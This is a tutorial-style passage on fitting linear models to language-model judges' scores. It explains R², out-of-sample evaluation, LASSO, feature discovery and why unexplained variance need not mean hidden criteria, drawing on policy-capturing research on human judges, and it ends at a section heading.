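# Linear models of language models' judgments and the meaning of unexplained variance

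## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and respond to text. People now use them as judges as well as writers, to grade essays, compare job applicants' cover letters, rank search results and pick the better of two answers from other language models. A model used as a judge returns a score or a choice, often with a paragraph of reasons, but the reasons are not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its result. So researchers often collect many of the judge's scores, describe the scored texts in terms a person can understand, and look for a simple formula that reproduces the scores from the descriptions.

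Suppose a language model rates 1,000 short arguments for persuasiveness, from 1 to 10. An analyst rates the same arguments on a couple of dozen features, such as evidence strength, logical coherence and economy of argument. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses these three labels for persuasiveness. The analyst then gives each feature a fixed weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum best predicts the language model's ratings. On arguments not used to choose the weights, the sum accounts for 30% of the variation in the ratings. What can the analyst conclude about the language model?

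The 30% figure is invented, but the set-up comes from a real study. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 matched pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Eight language models judged whether each reply would change the poster's view. The study then relates these judgments to nine features of the texts, including length, links, how often the original post used "I" and "my", and how little vocabulary the reply shared with the post. It reports how strongly each feature is associated with the judgments, but not how much of the variation all nine explain together.

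### Judgments, features and R²

An *item* is one text or case to be judged, here one argument. A *judgment* is the score, probability or choice the language model gives for an item. A *content feature* is a nameable property of an item, such as use of evidence or politeness, expressed as a number. The number can come from a human rater, a word count or another language model.

A *linear model* multiplies each content feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, usually with a constant, to predict the judgment. The fixed weight is the restrictive part. One more point of politeness adds the same amount whether the argument is already courteous or still rude, and whether its evidence is good or bad. Analysts often choose the weights with the LASSO, a method that sets many of them to zero. (The word "model" now covers two very different things: the language model is the large system under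 study, and the linear model is the analyst's little formula for imitating it.)

Say the analyst has fitted a linear model with just two features, each rated from 1 to 5, and has arrived at this:

prediction = 1 + 1 × evidence + 0.5 × politeness

The analyst tries it on five new arguments.

| Argument | Evidence | Politeness | Judgment | Prediction | Residual | Residual squared | Judgment's distance from the mean, squared |
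|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 25 | 25 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

The *residual* is the judgment minus the linear model's prediction. The language model gave argument A a 2 and the linear model predicts a 4, so the residual is −2.

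*Variance* measures how much the judgments differ from one another. The mean judgment is 5. The squared distances from that mean add up to 20, which is 4 per item, and this average is the variance. The squared residuals add up to 14. R² compares the two sums:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the mean) = 1 − 14/20 = 0.30

R² is 0 if an analyst ignores the features and guesses the mean every time, and 1 if the predictions are exact. *Out-of-sample R²* is measured on items the analyst did not use for fitting. It can be negative if the formula does worse than guessing the mean for those items. It is more trustworthy than R² on the items used for fitting, because weights chosen to fit one set of items partly fit chance patterns in that set.

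R² is unintuitive at first because it is based on squared errors. In the table, the typical error (the square root of the average squared residual) is about 1.7 points, a small improvement on the 2 points for someone who guesses the mean. Yet the correlation between predictions and judgments in the same five rows is 0.57, which would count as respectable in much of social science.

R² here measures how closely the linear model predicts the language model's judgments, whether or not those judgments are good. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that score school essays and reports the result separately from how well those models agree with human graders. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives a reason to separate the two measures. In several of its experiments, a linear imitation of a neural network closely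 matched the network's outputs but did worse at the network's task.

### Two tempting inferences

A high out-of-sample R², say 0.9, does not by itself show that the language model uses the features on the list, and a low one, say 0.3, does not by itself show that it uses something else that people have not thought of.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) provide a well-known example of reasoning from a low figure, though with images rather than text. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, they trained an algorithm to predict from mug shots which defendants a judge would jail. Age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied together explained 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan concluded that the algorithm had "discovered a great deal more as well". They had further evidence for this, but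 the question here is whether the 22.3% figure supports it.

Both inferences are about what would make the language model give a different score, but R² only measures how closely a formula's predictions match the scores it gave. The inferences still have some basis, since a low R² on plenty of data rules out that the language model is simply applying the analyst's kind of formula to the analyst's ratings.

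### Prediction and reliance

A feature *predicts* a judgment if knowing the feature helps an analyst guess the judgment. The judgment *relies* on the feature if changing only that feature would change the judgment.

A feature can predict a language model's judgments even if the model doesn't use it, because the properties of real texts are correlated. For example, arguments with more evidence tend to be longer. If a model responded only to length, the analyst's evidence ratings would still predict its scores. Evidence would then be a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the judgment only because it is correlated with the feature the model actually uses. Refitting the formula may not reveal this, especially if length is not on the list of features. Adding empty sentences to an argument without changing its evidence might reveal it.

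A cue that predicts a language model's judgments is easily mistaken for one the model relies on. In the ChangeMyView data, language models were more likely to call a reply persuasive when the original post contained more "I" and "my", but the count of these words was unrelated to whether the human posters changed their minds. Chen and colleagues write that language models "rely on a different set of textual cues than humans", but their regressions show only that the cues predict the models' judgments. Perhaps posts full of "I" concern personal matters, and the language models treat views on personal matters as easier to change. To test whether the models rely on the pronouns themselves, someone would have to rewrite the posts with fewer pronouns and the same content.

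The standard cautionary case is COMPAS, a commercial score that the US justice system uses to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still helped predict them when age and criminal history were included, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed the score and found that it does not seem to depend linearly on age. When they subtracted a curved age component, COMPAS no longer necessarily depended on race. A linear model cannot represent that curve, so it can attribute part of age's effect to a feature correlated with age. COMPAS may still depend on race, but ProPublica's linear model is not evidence that it does. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*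 (2018) makes the general point that even an imitation that performs almost identically to the original "might use completely different features".

Language models show the same gap. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification benchmarks. It found that models with similar predictions can differ sharply in their causal attributions, meaning which parts of the input drive the answer.

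An analyst who writes the items can avoid much of the correlation between their properties. Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 synthetic cover letters in which education, experience, school prestige and other properties were nearly uncorrelated, and they capped each property's correlation with the letter's length. Essays and arguments that people wrote for their own purposes lack these controls.

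### What "non-obvious" can mean

The low-R² inference is about features that people would not think of, and there are three ways to read that.

A feature can be absent from the analyst's list. The two-feature formula above omits humour, for example, although humour is an obvious reason to like an argument. A feature can also go unnoticed by human readers, who might miss a small difference in the rate of a common word because they would have to count to detect it. Or readers can notice a feature but not expect it to matter, or not in the way it does. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that language models tend to score short essays higher than human raters do. A teacher can see an essay's length at a glance but might not guess that it has this effect.

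Ludwig and Mullainathan tested more than the first of these readings, because the R² of 22.3% shows only that the known features left most of the variation in the algorithm's predictions unexplained. They showed people the mug shots and rewarded them for guessing correctly whom the judge would detain. These guesses did not account for the algorithm's success, as they should have if it had only picked up what people recognise in a face. Next they altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention and asked other participants to name what differed. The participants named two features, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

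Anyone can see that a face is heavy, but people had not thought that this would matter to a judge. The idea was new even to practitioners in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

The term *non-obvious feature* is best kept for a property that informed human readers would not notice or would not expect to matter. Whether a feature is missing from the list depends on the analyst, and anyone can check by reading the list. Showing that a feature is non-obvious requires finding out what readers notice and expect, which depends on the readers. For example, a linguist may spot a pattern of pronouns that a debate coach would miss.

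### Where the unexplained variance can come from

Argument C in the table has almost no evidence and little politeness. The linear model predicted a 3, but the language model gave it a 5. A gap like this has at least five possible explanations.

1. The judgment may be noisy, so that the language model would give C a 3 if the analyst asked again.
2. The language model may use the listed features in a non-linear way, for instance by counting evidence only when the claim is factual, while C makes a moral one.
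3. The analyst may have measured a listed feature badly, say by overlooking a well-chosen example that the language model took as evidence.
4. The list may omit an obvious feature, such as humour or clarity, that any reader would name.
5. The language model may respond to a non-obvious feature.

Someone who draws the low-R² inference is claiming only the last of these. They can also occur together. In the opening case, R² would be 0.30 whether the unexplained 70% was mostly noise, mostly one omitted feature, or a little of everything.

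One result shows that the milder explanations deserve to be taken seriously. Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay with 61 features. Linear models of a few summary scores built from those features reached an R² between 0.26 and 0.86. A flexible model that used the features individually, and allowed for curves and combinations, reached 0.81 to 0.95 on essays it had not been fitted to. Condensing the features and assuming linear effects both lowered the R², but the comparison does not separate the two effects. An analyst who saw the R² of 0.26 and went looking for hidden features would have missed that the features already measured could explain much more of the variance.

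### Why auditors need the answer

When an organisation hands decisions to a language model, someone must be able to check what those decisions depend on. Arnaudo and colleagues give this as one reason to look for named features. An auditor who relies on R² for this check can go wrong in two ways. If R² is high, the auditor may clear a hiring tool whose scores closely follow experience and skills but actually respond to the name of a school that correlates with them. If R² is low, the auditor may report hidden criteria in a tool that is only inconsistent.

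The remedies also differ. Averaging several runs reduces noise, and if researchers left out an obvious feature, they can add it. A criterion that nobody can name is a harder problem, because the person it counts against cannot contest it. Rudin and colleagues defend transparency in risk scores on this ground, arguing that defendants and the public should be able to scrutinise the calculation itself as a matter of fair procedure.

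## Building and scoring a linear model of a language model's judgments

The opening case of 1,000 arguments will serve as a running example, with a few invented details added. The language model judges each argument once, and its scores have a variance of 4. A second language model rates the arguments on 20 content features. The analyst then fits a LASSO to predict the scores from these ratings, and its out-of-sample R² is 0.30. Each step in this process involves a choice, and most of these choices can change the R².

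### Items and judgments

The analyst first chooses items for the language model to judge, and these must vary in the features being studied. If every argument in the set cites good evidence, a linear model can't show whether evidence matters. Arnaudo and colleagues generated their own cover letters and, to separate prestige from substance, added eight that were polished but thin and eight that were substantive but unpolished. Most studies use existing texts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, applied the procedure to 21 language models and 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses from 17 public collections.

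The analyst then collects the judgments, either as a score for each item or as a choice between two. When choosing between two items, many language models favour whichever comes first (or second) in the prompt. Cao and colleagues had their judges compare the responses on each attribute in both orders. Arnaudo and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the size of the positional preference along with the other parameters.

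### Where the features come from

Features traditionally come from a human codebook, a set of written definitions that people apply to each text. Two coders work independently, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) applies this standard to machine learning and requires a kappa of at least 0.70 for every feature. Using human coders gets expensive because, in the running example, two people rating 20 features on 1,000 arguments would have to make 40,000 ratings.

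Counting features of a text takes little computation and gives the same result every time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tries to predict which summaries are easy for people to judge but hard for language models. Its features include the number of words, sentences, digits and negations, plus up to 6,000 weighted frequencies of words and word pairs from the summary and up to 6,000 from the source text. But an analyst can't learn from a count of negations what an argument denies, or whether the denial is ironic.

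A second language model can rate features that depend on meaning, at a scale no team of coders could match. Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and ran a separate query for each one, which came to 182.7 million queries. The danger is that language models can agree with one another and still not measure what people mean by the word. For five features of news articles that required actual reading, Wang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.75 between two language models and 0.39 between people. (Noisy or mistaken feature scores also lower R², a problem for a later section.)

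In all three methods, someone has to think of the features, and a short list of nameable features can miss a lot. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of features on ten classification tasks, scoring them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, for which guessing gives 0.5. On fake reviews, 22 carefully screened features reached 0.60, while the same number of individual words reached 0.74. An *embedding*, a list of 3,072 unnamed numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, reached 0.86. So the reviews contained plenty of usable signal that the named features did not capture, some of it in individual words.

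The gap in R² is often smaller than that. *PluriHarms* (2026) predicted people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is with an R² of 0.273 using nameable features and 0.339 using 42 unnamed components of a language model's internal activity.

### Discovery with a sparse autoencoder

Automatic discovery is the fourth source of features, and its purpose is to find ones the analyst would not have listed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Their method works like this:

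1. Compute an embedding of each response and subtract one from the other. The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that describes how the two responses differ, in a form nobody can read.
2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that has to rebuild this list from just 32 numbers, of which only about four may differ from zero for any one pair. Under that restriction each of the 32 numbers tends to settle on one recurring kind of difference.
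3. For each of the 32, show a language model five pairs with large values and ask what distinguishes the responses. The answers are phrases such as "uses emojis".
4. Test the phrase. Another language model gets 300 other pairs and the phrase alone, and marks which response fits it better. If these marks don't correlate with the autoencoder's number, drop the feature.
5. Fit a logistic regression (explained below) that predicts the preferred response from the feature, holding the difference in length constant.

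On average, about 20 of the 32 features remained after the fourth step. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of compressing data, about five remained.

This study uses human preferences, but only at step 5. An analyst could replace them with a language model's choices without changing the other steps.

However, the method can miss even obvious features. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct. If a judge rewarded correct arithmetic, the autoencoder would probably not find that feature, and R² would be lower as a result. Researchers also choose the length of the feature list. On one collection, an autoencoder with 128 numbers instead of 32 gave 72 distinct features instead of 24, although across all the collections the longer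 lists predicted preferences no better.

### Discovery from pairwise comparisons

Arnaudo and colleagues get their features from what a language model writes when it compares two items. Their main test used 4,000 comparisons of 200 cover letters, with each letter appearing in 40. For each pair, a language model listed the differences and marked which letter had more of each quality. Another query then merged the different phrasings into shared features.

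The remaining problem is to turn thousands of scattered remarks into a score for every letter on every feature. For this they use a statistical choice model. It assumes that each letter has a hidden score on each feature. Write Δ for the first letter's score minus the second's, and σ for the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Then

P(the language model mentions the feature) = σ(f(Δ) + γ)

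P(it favours the first letter, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

The function f grows with the size of the gap, whichever letter scores higher. The constant γ measures how readily the language model mentions this feature regardless of what the letters contain, and β measures its preference for the first position. A computer then searches for the hidden scores that make the recorded remarks most probable. Features that go unmentioned also provide evidence, because they probably differ little between the two letters.

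The final step is to discard features whose scores cannot be estimated reliably from the data. This reduced the list from 32 features to 21. "Narrative framing and tone" was dropped, for example, because the language model's mentions of it did not fit any consistent ranking of the letters.

Arnaudo and colleagues could check the result because they had planted 18 properties in the letters when they wrote them, 16 of which a good method ought to recover. They counted a property as found if some discovered feature had a correlation above 0.4 with it. Their method found all 16. GPT-5.4 found 13 when it was given all the letters at once and asked for the features that distinguish them, but this cost $0.26, compared with $3.45 for their method.

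This is a good result for differences that a language model can put into words. The planted properties were all of that kind, and the letters stated them in plain sentences. The test does not cover properties that affect a language model's judgments without appearing in its remarks, and the low-R² inference is about those properties. The instructions also told the language model to leave out length.

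The advantage shrinks on real debates. Arnaudo and colleagues predicted which of two ChangeMyView replies had changed the poster's mind, testing on 800 pairs not used for fitting. They were right 62.6% of the time with 29 discovered features, 61.3% with 16 features that a language model proposed without seeing any debates, and 59.3% with reply length alone, but the margins of error overlap.

### Features that restate the judgment

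The analyst in the running example could easily raise R² by adding a 21st feature, "how convincing the argument is overall", and having the second language model rate it. R² might jump from 0.30 to 0.80, but the analyst would have learned only that the first language model finds arguments persuasive when the second finds them convincing.

Wang and colleagues call the missing quality *label disentanglement*, which means that a feature should carry information distinct from the thing it is meant to explain. Their worst case is the feature "mention of athlete or sports team", from an earlier method that sorts news articles into sports and everything else. By itself, this feature had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct answer and a balanced accuracy of 0.972, so the method's other feature could add almost nothing.

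Wang and colleagues' formal criterion caps the correlation between a feature and the label, and they discuss a cap of 0.60. A cap can't be the whole test, because if a judge scored essays almost entirely by length, length would also correlate with its scores at 0.94 and would be an excellent explanation. The difference between the two cases is whether someone could measure the feature without forming an opinion on the question the judge answered. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by also comparing each feature's wording with the question's and having people rate how much each feature reveals the answer.

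Subtler leaks are more common. A rater's overall impression of an argument may influence its scores for evidence and clarity, so Arnaudo and colleagues instructed the rater not to form one. Querying each feature separately, as *JudgeProfile* does, should also help. Identifiers can leak too. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* omits the name of the system that wrote each summary because a formula could use it to look up how that system usually fares.

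### The LASSO

With judgments and features in hand, the analyst needs weights. Let yᵢ be the judgment of item i and xᵢⱼ its score on feature j. The LASSO, in the form that Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, give it, picks the constant β₀ and the weights βⱼ that minimise

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first part adds up the squared residuals. The ½ only simplifies the algebra. The second part adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies the total by λ, the penalty. At λ = 0 the LASSO is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink until they are all zero and the formula predicts the mean for every item.

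The absolute value in the penalty makes many weights exactly zero. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the move. If a small move reduces the squared residuals by less than it adds to the penalty, the weight stays at zero. When the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the LASSO moves each ordinary regression weight towards zero by λ/n, where n is the number of items, stopping at zero. With λ/n = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. Analysts put features on a common scale first, since otherwise a length measured in characters would be penalized less than the same length measured in pages.

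The LASSO can select very few features. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used patterns in forecasters' written reasoning to predict how accurate each forecast was, and the LASSO kept two patterns, extreme confidence and confirmation bias. A weight of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, because the LASSO may keep a different one of several correlated features in each sample.

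Zhang and colleagues use a language model to set a separate penalty for each feature, with lower penalties for features the model predicts will matter. This makes sense for their application, predicting cancer types from genes, but it would be an odd choice for an analyst looking for features that nobody expects.

### Choosing the penalty and holding items out

If λ is too small, the weights fit chance patterns in the sample, and if it is too large, real effects disappear. The analyst chooses λ by *cross-validation*, first dividing the items into, say, ten equal parts, called folds. For each candidate λ, the analyst fits the weights on nine folds and predicts the tenth, repeating this until every fold has been predicted once. The analyst then adds up the squared errors for each candidate and picks the λ with the smallest total.

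The smallest total is a biased estimate of how well the formula will do on new items, because the analyst picked it for being the smallest. *Nested* cross-validation solves this with two loops. In the running example, the analyst sets aside 100 arguments, chooses λ by cross-validation within the other 900, fits the weights on those 900, and then predicts the 100. Repeating this ten times, with a different 100 set aside each time, gives every argument one prediction from a fit that never used it. Any other step that uses the judgments, such as choosing which features to keep, also belongs inside the inner loop.

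Random folds can still overestimate how well the linear model would predict judgments in new debates. Suppose the 1,000 arguments come from 50 debates, and the language model scores everything in the debate on nuclear power highly. A feature like technical vocabulary could then get a weight because it identifies that debate. *Grouped* splits keep this from inflating the score by putting all the arguments from one debate in the same fold. *Represented but misread* (2026) groups its folds by source. Cao and colleagues put three quarters of each collection in the training set and a quarter in the test set, so their results apply to new pairs from familiar collections. Either design can be right, depending on whether the aim is to predict judgments for new sources or familiar ones, but the grouped score will usually be lower.

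### Out-of-sample R² and why it can be negative

For held-out items the formula from the opening section stays the same, except for where the mean comes from:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for item i, and ȳ is the mean judgment across the items used for fitting. In the running example, the numerator averages 2.8 per argument and the denominator averages 4, which gives 1 − 2.8/4 = 0.30.

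An ordinary regression, scored on the items it was fitted to, cannot do worse than predicting the mean, because it could always have set every weight to zero. On new items it can do worse, so R² can be negative, with no lower limit. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives three possible reasons for a negative value. The features may lack information, or there may be too few items or the wrong formula for the task, neither of which involves missing features.

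The choice of mean has a smaller effect. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, which many analysts use, calculates ȳ from the held-out items, so the analyst could not have known it in advance. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, point out that if an analyst holds out one item at a time and pools the predictions, guessing the mean of the other items gives a negative R². For example, leaving out argument A, which scored 2 in the opening section's table, raises the mean from 5 to 5.75, so the guess for A is further off. Over all five arguments in the table, the squared errors add up to 31.25 instead of 20, and R² is −0.56. With 1,000 items, the same method gives an R² of about −0.002.

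Analysts also differ in how they combine folds. Hawinkel and colleagues recommend summing the squared errors over all folds and computing R² once. In their simulations, computing R² separately for each fold, using that fold's own variance, and then averaging gave values that were far too low when there were few items.

### Yes-or-no judgments

When the judge returns a choice, analysts usually switch to *logistic regression*, which applies the function σ to the weighted sum to get a probability of "yes". It can use the same penalty as the LASSO. Cao and colleagues fit a logistic regression of their judges' choices on the 87 attributes. They caution that a good linear fit does not imply that the judges combine attributes linearly.

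Several measures then replace R². The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" item, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Held-out log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual answer, and lower is better. The *Brier skill score* has the same form as R², but compares predicted probabilities with outcomes coded 0 and 1.

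None of these can be converted into a share of explained variance in the judge's underlying leanings. If a judge says "yes" with probability 0.7 to half of the items and 0.3 to the other half, a linear model that predicts these probabilities exactly is missing no features, and its predictions cannot be improved.

| Measure | Guessing | This linear model | Every answer predicted with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
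| R² against the judge's probabilities | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

The 0.16 is not an R², so there is no missing 84% to explain. When the probability behind a language model's choice is available, it is better to predict that probability rather than the choice itself.

A more useful comparison scores two predictors on the same items with the same measure. In the study by Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder's named features reached an average AUC of 0.672, while a more flexible predictor, a language model trained directly on the same preferences, reached 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the language model's improvement over guessing.

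Leakage can also produce a high score. Arnaudo and colleagues have a version of their method for auditing judges, in which a language model picks the better of two student essays and then names the winner's strengths. The fitted feature scores predict held-out verdicts with a Brier skill of 0.72 to 0.85. But those scores also come from verdicts, and each essay appears in 40 comparisons, so an essay that won most of its other comparisons gets a high total whatever the features are called. Predicting which strengths the language model will name is a better test of the features. On that test, the scores' skill is only 0.03 to 0.23, relative to a baseline of how often the language model tends to mention each feature.

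### Few items and many features

Each weight that an analyst estimates adds some error to the predictions, and with few items the errors are large. For ordinary regression there is an exact result if the features and the noise follow normal distributions. Let R²max be the figure that the best possible weights would achieve. With n items for fitting and p features, the expected squared errors give

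out-of-sample R² = 1 − (1 − R²max) × (n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

The table uses an R²max of 0.32 throughout, so the longer lists contain only extra features that add nothing.

| Items used for fitting | 5 features | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.37 |
| 50 | 0.24 | −0.17 | no unique fit |

The judge is the same in every cell, but an analyst using 20 features would report that they explain none of the variance in its judgments with 50 items and nearly a third with 1,000 items.

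The LASSO loses less accuracy than ordinary regression when most features are useless, but it still loses some. Hawinkel and colleagues used a close relative of the LASSO to predict ten traits of rapeseed and maize plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, with about 60 plants of each species. Three of the ten R² values were slightly negative. For the number of leaves on the rapeseed plants, R² was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.67.

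Studies of texts can also show a large drop under cross-validation. *Represented but misread* used nameable cues to predict the authorship of 300 short chat messages. The correlation between predicted and true authorship was 0.56 on the messages used for fitting and 0.40 under cross-validation, which gives squared correlations of 0.31 and 0.16.

The number of items needed depends on the features, and an analyst can find it by refitting on larger and larger subsets until the held-out figure stops rising. When Cao and colleagues did this with 87 attributes, using labels that came with the data sets instead of the judges' own choices, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labelled pairs. In the running example, with 1,000 arguments and 20 features, estimating the weights lowers the held-out figure by about 0.01, and the usual approximation gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. A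 shortage of arguments therefore accounts for almost none of the unexplained 70%.

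## What linear models of human judges showed

Decades before language models existed, psychologists were fitting linear models to the judgments of people such as clinicians, loan officers and weather forecasters. The method became known as *policy capturing*, because researchers took the fitted weights to be the judge's policy for combining information. The models left some of the variance in judgments unexplained, and researchers disagreed about what it was.

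In the classic experiments on human judges, unlike in the running example, the judge sees only a sheet of numbers covering the same variables for every case. Hoffman (1960) insisted on this in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. Any repeatable difference between judgments must come from those numbers, so the judge can't respond to humour or anything else the analyst forgot to list. The analyst also can't mismeasure the *cues* (the psychologists' word for features), because the judge and the formula get identical numbers. This leaves only two of the opening section's five explanations for a residual, noise and non-linear use of the cues.

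### Formulas that predict without describing

Hoffman reported on two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same profiles again several days later. A linear model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the first judge's ratings. That judge's reliability was 0.88, so the model had captured everything repeatable in the ratings.

The second judge had a correlation of 0.83 and a reliability of 0.84. Squaring 0.83 gives an R² of 0.69, which leaves 31% of the variance unexplained. About 16% of the variance was noise, since it did not recur. The remaining 15% recurred, but the linear model did not capture it.

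Even a model that fits a judge's ratings perfectly would not show how the judge arrives at them. Hoffman's example is a judge whose ratings always equal √(X² + Y² + 2XY), where X and Y are two positive cues. The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the ratings also always equal X + Y. No record of judgments could show whether the judge follows the first formula or just adds the cues.

Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. A chemist who reports CaCO₃ is right but hasn't identified the mineral. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces a judge's outputs but doesn't establish how the judge reached them.

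In one case Hoffman could compare the formula with the judge's own account. "Psychologist D" rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described an elaborate method. For instance, two of the scores counted only if both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a model that included these pairings and gave extra weight to extreme scores. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, while those of a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. Alternatively, D may have used patterns of scores that the weighted sum approximated better than Hoffman's model did.

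### Why linear models fit non-linear judges

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) summed up ten years of such research. For many kinds of clinical decision, a linear model predicted the judge's decisions about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed, even though many clinicians believed they were reading complicated patterns.

Dawes and Corrigan (1974) gave a reason why both could be true. *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) summarises their argument that linear models are robust when the relationships are *conditionally monotone*. A relationship is conditionally monotone if increasing a cue always moves the result in the same direction, whatever the other cues are, although the size of the change may vary. Non-linear terms then add little, even if the true rule is non-linear. Dawes and Corrigan were concerned with predicting real outcomes, but the same arithmetic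 applies to predicting a judge.

Suppose a perfectly consistent judge sees two uncorrelated cues, x and y, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The best linear model of this judge fits the judgments very well or very badly, depending on the rule the judge uses to combine the cues.

| The judge's rule | R² of the best linear model |
|---|---|
| Multiply the cues: x × y | 0.90 |
| Go by the weaker cue alone | 0.74 |
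| Multiply their distances from the midpoint: (x − 3) × (y − 3) | 0 |

An analyst who saw an R² of 0.90 would probably call the first judge linear, even though it never adds anything up. The third rule isn't monotone, because a higher x raises the judgment if y is above 3 and lowers it if y is below 3, just as a confident tone helps a well-supported argument and hurts a weak one. These two effects cancel out, so the linear model captures neither.

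Analysts often remove such reversals before fitting a model. Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, notes that in the successful linear models, researchers had coded or recoded each predictor so that it had a monotone relationship with the outcome. For example, a doctor's formula might use the distance from normal body temperature instead of the temperature itself. This recoding handles some of the non-linearity before the regression starts.

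### The lens model and the C term

R² compares a formula with a judge. The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds the truth. It treats the cues as a lens between the judge and some fact that the judge cannot observe directly. In one study by Einhorn, pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe the disease was. The cues were nine characteristics of the slides, and the fact was how many months each patient survived. (The ratings' correlation with survival was −0.001.)

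The analyst fits two linear models to the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the judgments. The two fits and their residuals together determine how accurate the judge is:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the linear model of the truth. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
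- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the linear model of the judge. Its square is the R² of the earlier sections, so the running example's 0.30 corresponds to an R_s of 0.55.
- G is the correlation between the two linear models' predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

For ordinary regressions on the cases used to fit them, the equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds regardless of the judge's psychology. If G = 0.9, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0.2, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.2 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.086. The judge's achievement is the sum, about 0.59.

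If the judge's residuals were only noise, they would be unrelated to the truth, and C would be about zero. A C of 0.2 means that when the judge's estimate is higher than the judge's own formula predicts, the truth also tends to be higher than the best formula from the cues predicts. The residuals therefore reflect some knowledge. When the judge sees only a sheet of numbers, that knowledge must be about how the cues combine, but with essays or interviews it could also come from a cue the analyst left out.

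A C of zero is harder to interpret because the judge may be noisy, or may depart from the formula consistently but in a way unrelated to the truth, for example out of prejudice. Noise also moves C toward zero. If half of the judge's residual variance in the example is noise, the repeatable half correlates with the truth's residuals at 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28.

The equation also shows that replacing the judge with the formula would improve accuracy. The formula's correlation with the truth is G·R_e, here 0.63, compared with the judge's 0.59. The replacement loses the 0.086 from the C term but gains 0.126 because R_s no longer shrinks the first term. This judge would need a C above 0.29 to beat the formula.

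### Goldberg's clinicians

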